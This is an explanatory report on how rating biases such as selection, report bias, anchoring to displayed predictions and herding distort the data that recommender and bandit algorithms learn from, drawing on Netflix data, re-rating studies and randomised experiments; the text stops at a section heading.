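# How users' rating habits bias the feedback that recommender and online learning algorithms learn from

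## What a rating is supposed to measure, and what the algorithm sees

Online platforms ask their users to rate films, drivers, restaurants, short videos and chatbot answers. Other customers read those ratings, and programs use them to decide what to show next. A recommender system, or recommender, is a program that searches a catalogue too large for anyone to browse and picks the few items a given person is likely to want. Most recommenders that learn from ratings treat a rating as a measure of how good the item was for the person who rated it. But people's ratings differ from their experience in systematic ways, and systematic errors damage learning in a way that random errors do not.

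### How a recommender predicts a rating

A recommender's data can be laid out as a table with a row for every user, a column for every film, and star ratings in the cells. Nearly all the cells are empty, because any one person has rated only a small share of the films, and the recommender predicts the missing ratings. Collaborative filtering, one of the most common methods, does this from past behaviour alone, assuming that people who agreed before will probably agree again. The simplest version finds users whose ratings resemble a given user's and averages the ratings they gave to a film that user has not seen.

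A more powerful version is matrix factorisation. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, build each prediction from four parts:

predicted rating = average of all ratings + the item's offset + the user's offset + the match between the user's tastes and the item's traits

In their example, all films average 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above that average, and Joe, a harsh grader, rates 0.3 below it. Before accounting for taste, the estimate for Joe and *Titanic* is therefore 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. To estimate how well a film suits a user's taste, the program gives each film and each user a short list of numbers (how serious the film is, how much Joe cares for serious films), multiplies them pair by pair and adds up the products. It learns the film and user offsets and these lists by making the squared gap between predicted and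 recorded ratings as small as possible, with a penalty on large values to avoid fitting chance patterns. *Latent Geometry of Taste* (2026) still applies the offsets before modelling individual preferences, because some users rate conservatively and others generously.

The target of that search is the recorded rating. If Joe gives four stars to films he enjoyed at a three-star level, the perfect recommender predicts four, and its accuracy score does not reflect the one-star difference.

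Koren and colleagues recognized that Joe's offset can change over time. A user who used to give an average film four stars may now give it three. They suggest that the user's scale may have drifted, that the user may rate each film relative to other recent ones, or that someone else in the household may now be doing the rating. They therefore let the offset vary with time, which improves prediction whatever the cause. That is enough for a company that only wants to predict Joe's next star rating, but the cause matters a great deal to a company that wants to show him good films.

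### What people say and what people do

Stars, likes and thumbs are explicit feedback, which users give deliberately to express an opinion. Clicks, purchases and watch time are implicit feedback, from which the algorithm has to infer a preference. Some papers, including *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), call both kinds "ratings". Here, "rating" refers only to explicit feedback.

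Implicit feedback also diverges from satisfaction. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that a click may be an accident and a purchase may be a gift. On YouTube Shorts, the same watch time can mean enjoyment or passive viewing (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, *Mend the Measurement Gap*, 2026). Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), compare the user to a party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips without quite meaning to. A kind host who refills the bowl may be making things worse, and in their model a platform that cares only about its users' welfare can harm them in the same way by maximising the time they spend. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the company's earlier rules for guessing interests had a precision of 48.3%,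 so fewer than half of the videos they marked as a true interest were one according to users' survey answers. These gaps are a good reason to ask people directly, and this report is about the answers they give.

### Bandits and regret

Some recommenders learn from a fixed table of past ratings. Other programs learn as they go, and their own choices determine which data they get. The standard model of this is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. In each round, the algorithm picks one option, called an arm, and receives a reward. It learns nothing about the arms it didn't pick. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a news site that shows each visitor one headline and records whether the visitor clicks. The site can only find out whether another headline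 would have done better by showing it to somebody, which risks wasting that visit. Researchers call this the tradeoff between exploration (trying arms to learn about them) and exploitation (using the arm that looks best now).

Regret is the usual measure of how well an algorithm handles the tradeoff:

regret after T rounds = T × (average reward of the best arm) − (sum of the average rewards of the arms the algorithm chose)

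If two items are worth 0.6 and 0.7 to users, showing the worse one adds 0.1 to regret each time, so showing it a thousand times adds 100. A useful algorithm has sublinear regret, meaning that its average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. Simple methods can achieve this. Slivkins proves it for one that cycles through the arms and drops an arm once the data show it to be worse than another. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so running it for four times as many rounds about doubles the regret.

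An algorithm that doesn't explore can fail even when all the feedback is honest. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) describes a classic example. Two arms each give a reward of 0 or 1, the algorithm tries each once, and by bad luck the better arm gives 0 and the worse one gives 1. If the algorithm always picks the arm with the highest average so far, it never returns to the better arm, and its regret grows linearly. The paper then shows that this kind of failure remains typical when self-interested users choose the arms, even if each user makes several choices in a row and so has some reason to experiment.

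All these results assume that the algorithm observes the reward. In recommendation, the reward is often a rating. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers read comics from five series and score each comic from 1 to 9 for enjoyment. The algorithm used that score as its reward. This is a natural choice, but it treats a reader's score and their enjoyment as the same thing when they are different.

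### Outcome, selection, report

The outcome is how good or bad a film or dinner is for the user who watches or eats it. The algorithm is meant to increase this outcome, but nobody records it. The user then either rates the item or doesn't, and this selection determines which outcomes are reflected in the data at all. If the user does rate it, the algorithm records a report. The report depends on the outcome, but also on the user's personal scale (Joe's harshness), the numbers on the screen at the time, and history: what this user rated before, how often the platform has shown the item, and how other people rated it. Herding, in which reports move toward the ratings others have already left, is one example of this dependence on history.

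*Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback* (Tang and Ho, 2019) models part of this mathematically. Each arm has a quality between 0 and 1, which is the probability that a user has a good experience with it. The algorithm observes only a positive or negative report, not the experience itself. The probability of a positive report depends on the arm's quality, the share of its reports so far that are positive, and how many reports it has. If that probability always equals the arm's quality, reports match quality on average and can stand in for experiences. Tang and Ho measure regret in experiences rather than reports, which is the right choice because collecting positive reports for mediocre items doesn't help users. Every user in their model leaves a report, so the model doesn't account for selection.

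On real platforms, ratings come from a highly selected sample. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks some viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of those who see it respond, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. The question appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so people who swipe away at once are never asked. Li and colleagues treat the answers as users' true satisfaction, citing the theory of experienced utility, which holds that asking people about their experience is an effective way to learn how they felt. They also show that viewers who answered "Dissatisfied" engaged with that video less than they usually do. This agreement is somewhat reassuring,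 but both signals could still differ from what viewers experienced.

With outcomes and reports on the same scale, the average rating splits exactly into three parts:

average recorded rating = average outcome of all users + (average outcome of raters − average outcome of all users) + average of (report − outcome) among raters

A rating combines the outcome itself, the effect of selection in who rates, and report bias, a systematic gap between what people report and what they experienced. The platform sees only the total, so a change in the rating could come from a change in the outcome, in who rates, or in how they report.

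Suppose a restaurant's average rating rises from 4.0 to 4.3. The food may have improved, or customers may now give five stars to the same dinner that used to earn four, which is a case of rating inflation (ratings rising by more than satisfaction does). The average can also rise because fewer unhappy customers leave ratings. Suppose half of 100 customers think the dinner is worth five stars and the other half think it is worth three. When everybody rates, the average is 4.0. If half of the unhappy customers stop rating, the remaining 75 ratings average 4.33, although the dinners are no better and customers still mean the same thing by each star.

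The cases can overlap. If harsh graders leave and generous ones arrive, report bias rises even though no individual has changed habits. Ratings can also fall because people who see too much of the same thing enjoy it less, which is called satiation. An algorithm that corrected for that drop would discard true information.

### Why noise averages out and bias does not

People's ratings also vary at random. Joe might give the same film three stars on Monday and four on Friday for no reason. Averaging more ratings reduces this kind of error. For unbiased rewards between 0 and 1, Slivkins shows that the average of n samples almost always lies within √(2 log T / n) of the true value, where T is the total number of rounds. With T at 100,000, that margin is about 0.48 after 100 ratings and about 0.048 after 10,000. But more ratings don't reduce bias. If ratings are biased by 0.3, their average settles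 0.3 away from the true value.

Some biases are harmless for some purposes. Joe rates every film 0.3 stars lower than he would if he were fair, which doesn't change the order of his films as long as the scale has room. A very generous user may run out of room and give five stars to both good and superb films, so the ratings no longer distinguish them. Bias also causes errors when a platform pools ratings across users, because an item rated mostly by harsh graders will look worse than it is. Recommenders use user offsets to correct for this.

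When the shift in a rating depends on the item's history, items with different histories get different shifts, and a per-user offset cannot remove the difference. The algorithm also influences that history by choosing what to show.

Take item A, worth 0.6 to users on average, and item B, worth 0.7. Leave noise out entirely. Each showing of an item adds 0.1 to what users report about it, up to a maximum of 0.3:

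| Showing | Report on A | Average for A so far | Report on B | Average for B so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.825 | 1.00 | 0.925 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

A has been in the catalogue for a while and has been shown six times, while B is new and has been shown once. A therefore averages 0.85 against B's 0.80, and an algorithm that compares averages keeps showing A, the worse item. A's average then rises slowly toward 0.90, B is never shown again, and regret grows by 0.1 every round. A head start of four showings is enough for this to happen. Unlike the case of the two arms that pay 0 or 1, this one involves no bad luck. With honest reports, the algorithm would have compared 0.6 with 0.7 and switched to B as soon as it had tried it.

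In every row of the table B is ahead by 0.1, so comparing the items at equal numbers of showings would give the right answer. Exploration would also work, because two more showings of B would lift its average to 0.90, past A's. But both fixes work only if reports inflate on the same schedule for both items. If only A's reports inflate, perhaps because an enthusiastic early rating pulls the later ones up, B's average stays at an accurate 0.70 while A's rises toward 0.90, and showing B more often won't help. The platform would have to know that A's reports had inflated, but A's record of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 looks just like that of an item people grow to like.

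## Re-rating studies and rating logs: how stable one person's ratings are

The simplest way to check a rating is to ask for it again. Suppose Joe gave *Titanic* four stars in March and three in May, without watching it in between. Either he thinks less of the film now or he is using the stars differently, and we can't tell which from the two ratings alone. In re-rating studies, which go back at least to 1995, people do contradict their own earlier ratings.

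### Asking the same person twice

*Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior* (Said and Bellogín, 2018) reports a re-rating study run in April and May 2011 on Moviepilot, a commercial film site with more than a million users. Volunteers saw films picked at random from those they had already rated and scored them again on the site's usual scale of 0 to 10 in half-point steps. The new scores weren't added to their profiles, so they couldn't affect their recommendations. Volunteers could skip any film, and the researchers kept only people who scored at least 20. That left 306 people and 6,299 second scores, or about 20.6 each, so nearly everyone must have stopped soon after reaching 20.

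The design has some weaknesses. A few hundred volunteers out of a million users are unlikely to be typical. When people skip films they barely remember, the remaining ratings are for films they are sure about, which probably makes ratings look steadier than they are. Users had entered their first score at some point before the survey, so the time between the two scores varied. Some people may have changed their minds in between, which the method also counts as inconsistency.

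According to Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) had people rate the same films at three different times and in varying orders for *Rate It Again*. A third rating helps distinguish random variation from a change of opinion. A sequence of four, three, four suggests carelessness, while four, three, three suggests that the person came to like the film less or remembered their previous answer.

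Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, found that users rate fairly consistently across different rating scales, so the choice of scale seems to matter less than one might expect. They also tested how people rate when a site displays its own prediction, which is a separate problem.

### The magic barrier

If people contradict themselves, no program can predict their ratings perfectly. Researchers call the lowest error that any program could reach the magic barrier. They usually measure error as the root-mean-square error, or RMSE: square the gap between each predicted and actual rating, average the squares, and take the square root. Said and Bellogín derive the barrier from a simple model:

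rating = the user's expected rating for the film + random error

The expected rating is the average of what the user would answer if asked many times, and the random error averages zero. The best possible program would know every expected rating and predict exactly that. Its remaining error is the barrier:

magic barrier = √(average variance of the random error)

If Joe gives a film three stars half the time and four stars the other half, the prediction with the lowest RMSE is 3.5, which is off by half a star every time. Predicting 4 is right half the time and a full star off the other half, which raises the RMSE from 0.5 to about 0.71. When a program's RMSE on some set of ratings is below the barrier, Said and Bellogín conclude that it has probably fitted the noise in that set and won't do as well on new ratings.

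To estimate the barrier on Moviepilot, they computed the mean of each pair of scores and averaged the squared distances from that mean. This puts the barrier too low, because the survey, which Said and colleagues first reported in *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* (2012), collected only two scores per film from each user. The mean of two scores is always halfway between them, even when the user's true average is not, so the calculated variance is on average half its real size. Multiplying the barrier by √2 (about 1.41) would correct for this if the errors in the two scores were independent, but they may not be. A user who remembers the first score and repeats it makes the barrier look lower still, while a user who has really changed their mind makes it look higher.

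The bigger limitation is that the model takes the user's average answer as the truth. Users who overrate every film by exactly one star give each film the same rating every time, so their personal barrier is zero. Re-rating can measure random error, but it can't detect a bias that is the same both times.

People also differ in how consistently they rate, and Said and Bellogín tried to identify the inconsistent raters without asking anyone to rate twice. Their measure, coherence, is based on how widely a user's ratings spread within each genre. Someone who gives three action films 4, 4 and 3; two comedies 1 and 2; and two horror films 3 and 3 is more coherent than someone who gives the same films 5, 4 and 3; 1 and 5; and 2 and 5. Among the Moviepilot volunteers, the more coherent users had lower personal barriers, with rank correlations of about −0.4 for the best version of the measure (−1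 would be a perfect inverse match). The number of films a user had rated was barely correlated with their barrier, at −0.07. In the site's full set of 12.8 million ratings, predictions were also more accurate for the coherent users.

A coherent user's ratings can still reveal little about their tastes. A user who gives every film four stars is perfectly coherent and trivial to predict, but those ratings contain no information about which films the user liked.

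The same worry applies to attempts to clean up the data. Amatriain and colleagues used second ratings to remove noise from the first ones, which improved recommendation accuracy substantially. Since nobody will re-rate a whole catalogue, they also measured the gains from re-rating only part of it. Sguerra and colleagues describe another method that needs no second rating. It deletes any rating that lies too far from the algorithm's own prediction, and this improves accuracy too. But it also discards informative ratings, such as a low rating from a user who hated a film that similar people loved. *Critique on Natural Noise in Recommender Systems* criticizes research on rating noise for concentrating on accuracy, always measured on stored data, when a recommender is meant to serve the individual user.

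### Memory and the previous film

Bollen and colleagues (2012), in *Remembering the Stars?*, found that people give lower ratings the longer ago they experienced an item. If so, a new subscriber who rates films they watched years ago will give them lower ratings than someone who rates each film right after watching it. A recommender that pools their ratings will undervalue films that people tend to rate long after watching them.

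Whether the late rating is wrong depends on what a rating is supposed to measure. If it is supposed to measure enjoyment on the night, the drop is report bias, because that enjoyment can't have changed. But someone who has had a year to think about a film may have a better-considered opinion of it.

A user's rating can also depend on the film they rated just before. It can move toward the previous rating, which is called assimilation, or away from it, which is called contrast, as when a decent thriller looks poor straight after a great one. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) found a pattern that looks like assimilation in Netflix records, where the ratings a user gives in a single day tend to cluster around one value. Koren suggests that the ratings may influence each other, but the user's mood that day or a shared account could also be responsible. People might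 also rate a batch of old favourites together. Experiments that control which items people see and in what order, including those that keep showing them similar items, can better separate these explanations.

### Six years of Netflix ratings

Koren's analysis uses old data, with ratings from December 31, 1999 to December 31, 2005, which Netflix released for a contest to make its recommender, Cinematch, 10% more accurate. But the dataset is far larger than any survey of volunteers, with more than 100 million dated ratings of 17,770 films from about 480,000 customers. Koren keeps only the latest rating for each user and film, so the analysis tracks how a person's ratings of different films shift over time, not how they re-rate the same film.

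The starting point is the familiar sum without the taste match, which Koren calls the baseline. Here both offsets can change:

baseline on day t = average of all ratings + user's offset on day t + film's offset on day t

A film's reputation changes slowly, so its offset gets one adjustment for each period of about ten weeks, 30 in all. Users are more erratic. Each user's offset has a fixed part, a gradual drift and a separate adjustment for every day on which that user rated something:

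user's offset on day t = fixed offset + drift rate × (distance in days from the user's average rating date)^0.4 + adjustment for day t

The drift term is negative before the average date and positive after it, or the reverse if the drift rate is negative. Koren picked the power of 0.4 by testing. It makes the drift grow more slowly further from the average date, so a rating 1,000 days away shifts only about two and a half times as much as one 100 days away. The average customer rated on 40 different days and so gets about 40 daily adjustments.

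Koren then measured how much each addition improved predictions of later ratings:

| Baseline | RMSE, in stars |
|---|---|
| Fixed offsets only | 0.9799 |
| Film offsets vary by period | 0.9771 |
| User offsets also drift gradually | 0.9731 |
| User offsets also vary by day | 0.9605 |
| User's spread of ratings also varies | 0.9555 |

Accounting for gradual drift helps only a little, even though the ratings span six years. About two thirds of the improvement between the first row and the fourth comes from the daily adjustments. These only help when the program already has other ratings from the same user on the same day, so they can't help choose a film for next month.

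The last row accounts for how widely each person uses the scale. The program multiplies a film's offset by a number that is specific to the user and can change from day to day. A film rated 0.6 above average then counts as 0.9 above for a user whose number is 1.5, and 0.3 above for a user whose number is 0.5.

None of the models in this table accounts for individual taste. Even the most elaborate baseline would recommend practically the same films to everyone, yet its error of 0.9555 is only slightly worse than the 0.9514 of Cinematch, a working commercial recommender. A large part of a model's accuracy score therefore depends on how well it captures the way people use the stars. Koren similarly says that the baseline captures the part of the data less relevant to recommendation, and that modelling this part well gives a cleaner view of the rest.

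In the full model, with 50 taste numbers for each user and film, letting the user's offset and tastes and the film's offset change over time also cut the error, from 0.8952 to 0.8824. The contest's winners reached 0.8554, and according to the 2010 version of Koren's paper, these methods played a central role in that result. As an alternative, Koren tried giving old ratings less weight, but predictions were best with no discount. Users did change, but discounting their old ratings lost too much information about which films go together.

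Koren and Bell's survey *Advances in Collaborative Filtering* gives time effects as a prime example of extra information that makes predictions significantly more accurate. Some research on consistency has moved from star ratings to behaviour, which can be recorded repeatedly without asking people to rate anything again. Sguerra and colleagues took about 11 million plays and skips from the music service Deezer and measured how predictably people listened to a song, given how often they had already played it. They treated the signal as less reliable when listening and skipping were about equally likely, and using this uncertainty made recommendations more accurate. Inconsistency is still hard to tell from a real change in taste, though, because a listener who starts skipping a song may just have tired of it.

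### Why the average rose

Koren also used the model to study two patterns in the Netflix averages. One is that films got higher ratings the longer they had been in the data. Older films might be better, or people might choose them more carefully, while watching new releases even when they aren't a good fit. Koren split the model's predictions into the baseline and the part that reflects the match between user and film. The match improved steadily as films aged, while the baseline stayed almost flat except for one stretch. Among films at least 1,500 days old, which accounted for about 44 million ratings, the baseline didn't rise at all.

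So the more likely explanation is selection, meaning a change in who watches and rates the film. An algorithm that compares plain averages will rank a new film below an equally good old one, because the new film's audience includes more people whose tastes it doesn't suit.

The other pattern is a sudden jump in early 2004, when the average rating went from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6. Koren considers three explanations, which happen to line up with outcome, report and selection:

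- Netflix got better at matching people with films, so they enjoyed what they watched more.
- Something made people rate more generously. Koren's hypothetical example is a change in the labels beside the stars, with five stars going from "superb movie" to "loved it".
- Newer customers were less demanding than the early adopters.

The last explanation fails because customers who had been rating since before 2003 also show a strong upward shift. To test the other two, Koren again split the predictions into a baseline and the match between users and films. The match began to improve in early 2004 and kept improving, which supports the explanation that recommendations got better. The baseline jumped once, by a smaller amount, at about the same time, which Koren interprets as a change in how people used the scale.

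That reading is plausible, but the split can't establish it. The baseline includes the film offsets, so it would have risen if Netflix had started steering customers toward films that everybody likes, even if nobody's standards had changed. Any improvement in the service that pleased all customers equally would also have raised it. Both parts of the split were learned from the same star ratings, with no separate measure of how much people enjoyed the films. Koren says that finding the cause may require more information about what happened at the time. Showing the new labels to a random half of customers would have revealed whether they were the cause.

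## Experiments on displayed numbers: anchoring and herding

Koren's Netflix records weren't enough to determine why ratings jumped in 2004, but a randomised experiment can isolate the effect of a single change. If a random half of an episode's viewers see a high number beside it and the rest see a low one, any difference between the two groups' average ratings is due to the number or to chance.

Psychologists call the pull of a number on a later judgment anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of African countries in the United Nations. The estimates moved toward the number the wheel had landed on. It wasn't obvious that anchoring would affect ratings too, because most people don't know how many African countries are in the United Nations, but they presumably do know whether they liked the comedy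 they just watched.

### Altered predictions

In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley and colleagues tested whether displayed predictions influence ratings by asking people to rerate films they had rated before. When the screen showed no prediction, people mostly gave the same rating again. When it showed a fake prediction one point above or below their earlier rating, their new ratings tended to shift in the same direction.

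These people were rating from memory, so those who couldn't remember whether a film was a three or a four may have reasonably taken the site's prediction as a hint. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) avoided this problem in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* by having people rate things they had just watched or read. The journal version of their three experiments, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, followed in 2013.

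In the first experiment, 206 paid participants watched at least 20 minutes of the same little-known sitcom episode and rated it from 1 to 5 in half-star steps. A control group of 29 saw no prediction and gave the episode 3.22 on average. Everyone else saw a rating that a recommender had supposedly predicted for them, but that was actually chosen at random to be either 1.5 or 4.5. Some saw it before the episode and some after. Some of the participants who saw it before the episode also read that the system was in early development and its prediction was tentative.

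| Timing and wording | Average rating after seeing 4.5 | Average rating after seeing 1.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode, confident wording | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.70 |
| After the episode, confident wording | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, tentative wording | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.25 |

A made-up number moved ratings by more than half a star when the wording was confident, but with the tentative wording the gap was small enough to be chance. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that people discount a number they don't trust, so anchoring on a prediction isn't purely a reflex to seeing a number. That's plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it because each cell of the table has only about 30 people. Given the spread of their ratings, the drop from 0.70 to 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.35, so it could easily be chance.

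The second experiment used a real recommender. It collected ratings from 197 new participants for shows they knew, predicted their ratings for shows they hadn't seen, and picked one with a prediction between 2.5 and 3.5, which left room to alter it. Participants then saw the true prediction, the prediction plus 1.5, the prediction minus 1.5, or no number at all. Because they watched different shows, their raw ratings weren't comparable, so Adomavicius and colleagues measured the shift in each rating:

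shift = user's rating − system's unaltered prediction

This shift is called "RatingDrift" in the study, though it does not mean drift over time. The average shift was +0.40 after a raised prediction and −0.12 after a lowered one. It was nearly the same for people who saw the true prediction (0.13) and people who saw no prediction (0.14).

The third experiment used jokes, which are short enough for one person to rate dozens. Each of 61 participants rated 50 jokes so that the recommender could learn their taste, then rated 40 more, each shown with a predicted rating. Ten of those predictions were genuine. The other 30 were raised or lowered by half a star, one star or one and a half stars, with five jokes for each of the six changes.

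| Alteration of the displayed prediction | Average shift |
|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.53 |
| −1.0 | −0.41 |
| −0.5 | −0.23 |
| None | −0.20 |
| +0.5 | +0.07 |
| +1.0 | +0.28 |
| +1.5 | +0.53 |

The effect of altering the displayed prediction was roughly linear. Each star added to the prediction raised the rating by about 0.35 stars, and the effect per star didn't shrink with larger alterations, at least up to a star and a half. The effect varied a lot between people, though. The correlation between the alteration and the shift in rating averaged 0.37 across participants but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so some people followed the number closely and others ignored it or went slightly the other way.

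*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022), a review of this research, puts the effect at 0.35 stars for each star of difference in the displayed number and reports that it also appears with films and songs. But the 0.35 figure comes from jokes. In the two television experiments, the displayed numbers were three stars apart, so the gaps of 0.70 and 0.52 stars in users' ratings amount to 0.23 and 0.17 per star. Perhaps people hold firmer opinions about a show they have watched for 20 minutes than about a joke they read in ten seconds. For a platform that shows films, half the joke figure might be a better guess.

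It's also unclear whether high displayed numbers affect ratings more than low ones. In the first experiment, the low number had the larger effect relative to the control group. In the second, about half the participants happened to get the same comedy, and among them only the high number had a clear effect. Adomavicius and colleagues attribute this to quirks of the particular shows. Across all shows in the second experiment, high and low numbers shifted ratings about equally.

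### Numbers, bars and stars

Displaying predictions differently might make them distort ratings less. In *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) tested seven display designs, again with jokes, raising some predictions and lowering others by one star. The table gives the difference between the average shift after raised predictions and the average shift after lowered ones.

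| Display | Gap in stars |
|---|---|
| Number, precise | 0.80 |
| Number, vague | 0.77 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 |
| Graphic, precise | 0.49 |
| Graphic, vague | 0.48 |
| Binary | 0.45 |

The raised and lowered predictions were two stars apart. For each star of that difference, the worst display shifted ratings by 0.40 stars and the best by 0.22. No display removed the effect. Making the prediction vaguer made almost no difference, but graphics such as rating bars biased ratings much less than numbers did.

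A second experiment in the same paper suggests that bars help mainly when users answer in a different format. It varied both the display and the answer format, each of which could be a number or a graphic. The gap was 0.79 when both were numbers and 0.70 when both were graphics. When the formats differed, it fell to 0.49 and 0.55. So the graphics in the first experiment probably did well because people were answering in numbers, which made the prediction harder to copy. A site that replaced its numbers with bars and also let users answer on a bar would lose most of the benefit.

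The 2022 review reports that one format, a plain list of recommended items without ratings, had no detectable pull. Lists that displayed predicted ratings had the usual effect. Telling people that an item is among their best matches therefore doesn't seem to be enough, and the problem mainly concerns platforms that show a number next to the item. These include any shop or film site that displays an average score, even if it makes no personal predictions, but not a video feed that just plays the next clip.

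### Other people's votes

An average score summarises other people's opinions, so a shift in ratings toward it is both anchoring and herding. The review describes an experiment with jokes that compared the effects of showing average scores and personal predictions. High and low averages shifted ratings about as much as high and low personal predictions did. Showing both together shifted ratings no more than showing one, and the personal prediction then seemed to have more influence than the average.

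Unlike participants in a laboratory experiment who each see one number, people who follow a rating on a website change it for the next visitor, so a small push at the start could grow. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested this in *Social Influence Bias*, using a news site where users vote comments up or down. The site resembled Reddit, but the researchers couldn't name it for legal reasons, according to MIT News. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 comments an up-vote, a down-vote or no added vote. They needed to randomise because a comment with a high score might simply be good, in which case later up-votes would not be evidence of herding.

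The false up-vote made further up-votes 32% more likely. This increase is relative, so if five viewers in 100 would normally up-vote a comment, six or seven now did. These comments finished with scores 25% higher on average. False down-votes had no such effect on final scores. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a blog post about the study, Taylor (2013) explains that some users responded to a down-vote by adding their own while others up-voted to correct it, and the two reactions cancelled out.

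Because of this asymmetry, the effects of random early votes didn't cancel out across comments. On this site, comments that got an undeserved early up-vote kept their gains, while those that got an undeserved down-vote recovered. The random votes therefore raised the average score, a bias that more data wouldn't remove.

A higher score could still come from selection, if people who like a comment are more likely to vote once they see that others liked it. Taylor reports that the researchers followed the same users over time and found little sign of such selection. Among the groups of users that did vote, up-votes made up a larger share of their votes on the boosted comments. The researchers call this "opinion change", but they observed only a change in votes. A user who up-votes to go along with the crowd would look the same in the data as one who was persuaded.

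*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports similar experiments on Reddit itself, with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, but found a different effect from down-votes. Glenski and Weninger gave some items one random vote within an hour of posting and recorded the score four days later, excluding their own vote. An up-vote raised the final score of posts by 11% on average and made a post 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000 points. A down-vote lowered the score of posts by about 5%. For comments, an up-vote made no clear difference to the average score, while a down-vote cut it by 37%.

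The sites rank things differently, which may explain the conflict. According to Glenski and Weninger, the earlier site listed comments by recency, so a vote had less influence on who saw them. Reddit moves a post up the page when its score rises, so more people see it and vote on it, and most votes are up-votes. One extra up-vote can therefore lead to a higher score even if it doesn't change how any reader judges the post. Glenski and Weninger think this accounts for most of the gain. Reddit also shows only the top 200 comments by default, so in a long thread one down-vote can be enough to hide a comment. The 37% figure is also uncertain because most comments get hardly any votes, a few get thousands, and the paper's statistical tests on comments don't all give the same result.

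The Reddit experiments are still useful because many recommenders work like Reddit and promote whatever scores well. But an item's total score depends on both how many people saw it and what they thought of it. The 32% figure describes the chance that a given viewer up-votes, which is a much better measure of herding.

### Does the number change the enjoyment or only the report?

Suppose someone sees a prediction of 4.5 stars, watches the episode and gives it four stars instead of three. The prediction may have put them in a good mood and made them enjoy the episode more, which would be a real improvement in the outcome. If they enjoyed it no more than they would have otherwise, the extra star is report bias.

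Anchoring doesn't require a change in enjoyment. The best evidence is the group in the sitcom experiment that saw the number only after the episode, too late for it to affect how much they enjoyed watching. The gap between the high and low groups was still 0.55 stars. The film re-rating experiment also supports this, since people had watched those films long before.

When people see the number before watching, it could still affect their ratings partly by changing how much they enjoy the show. The gap in that case was 0.70, and Adomavicius and colleagues found no significant difference between the two timings. But with about 30 people per group, the margin of error on the difference is roughly two thirds of a star either way, so showing the number first might add nothing to the gap or quite a lot. Viewing time could have provided a check that didn't rely on ratings, because participants could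 stop after 20 minutes or watch the rest of the episode. If a high prediction makes a show more enjoyable, more people should watch to the end, but the 2011 paper doesn't compare how long they watched.

The display experiments give a rough idea of how much of the effect arises when people fill in the answer. The gap averaged about 0.75 stars when the prediction and the rating used the same format, and 0.52 when they didn't. How much someone enjoyed a joke shouldn't depend on whether they later report it with a number or on a bar, so around 30% of the effect seems to come from the matching format alone. The rest could come from the prediction changing how much people enjoyed the jokes, or from people treating it as information about their own taste.

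In another set of experiments that the 2022 review describes, participants named a price between 0 and 99 cents for songs shown with altered predicted ratings. Each added star raised the price they would pay by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first. (The Carlson School of Management, where some of the researchers work, reports 10 to 15%.) Participants were spending real money, and prices were on a different scale from the ratings, so careless copying can't fully explain the effect. But buyers pay for future listening, and a prediction from a system that knows their taste gives them a reason to expect the song to grow on them. They could therefore pay more without having enjoyed the sample more.

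People on real sites usually see the site's predictions before they choose, and these can change what they expect. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites a field experiment on the film site MovieLens in which recommendations changed how much members expected to like films they hadn't seen. In the paper's own study, MovieLens asked members to guess how they would rate films they hadn't seen. Their guesses correlated 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's predictions.

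That could be anchoring too, since someone who has written down four stars may feel bound to give four stars. Chen and colleagues checked this using members who had rated a film years earlier, forgotten about it and reported it as unseen. Their guesses correlated 0.67 with their old ratings, which the later guesses can't have influenced. Some dim memory of the film may have helped, but the result suggests that the guesses mostly reflect members' knowledge of their own taste. However, the sample in the main comparison is tiny and selected, as only 551 of the 26,020 guesses led to a usable rating.

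Overall, the evidence favours the view that displayed numbers change the ratings people report rather than their opinions, at least for things they have just watched or read. Most of this evidence comes from single sessions with paid participants, and the 2022 review lists how long the effect lasts as an open question. If someone who rated a show 4 under the influence of a high prediction would still rate it 4 a month later without seeing a number, it would be harder to call that rating a mistake.

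### How a prediction confirms itself

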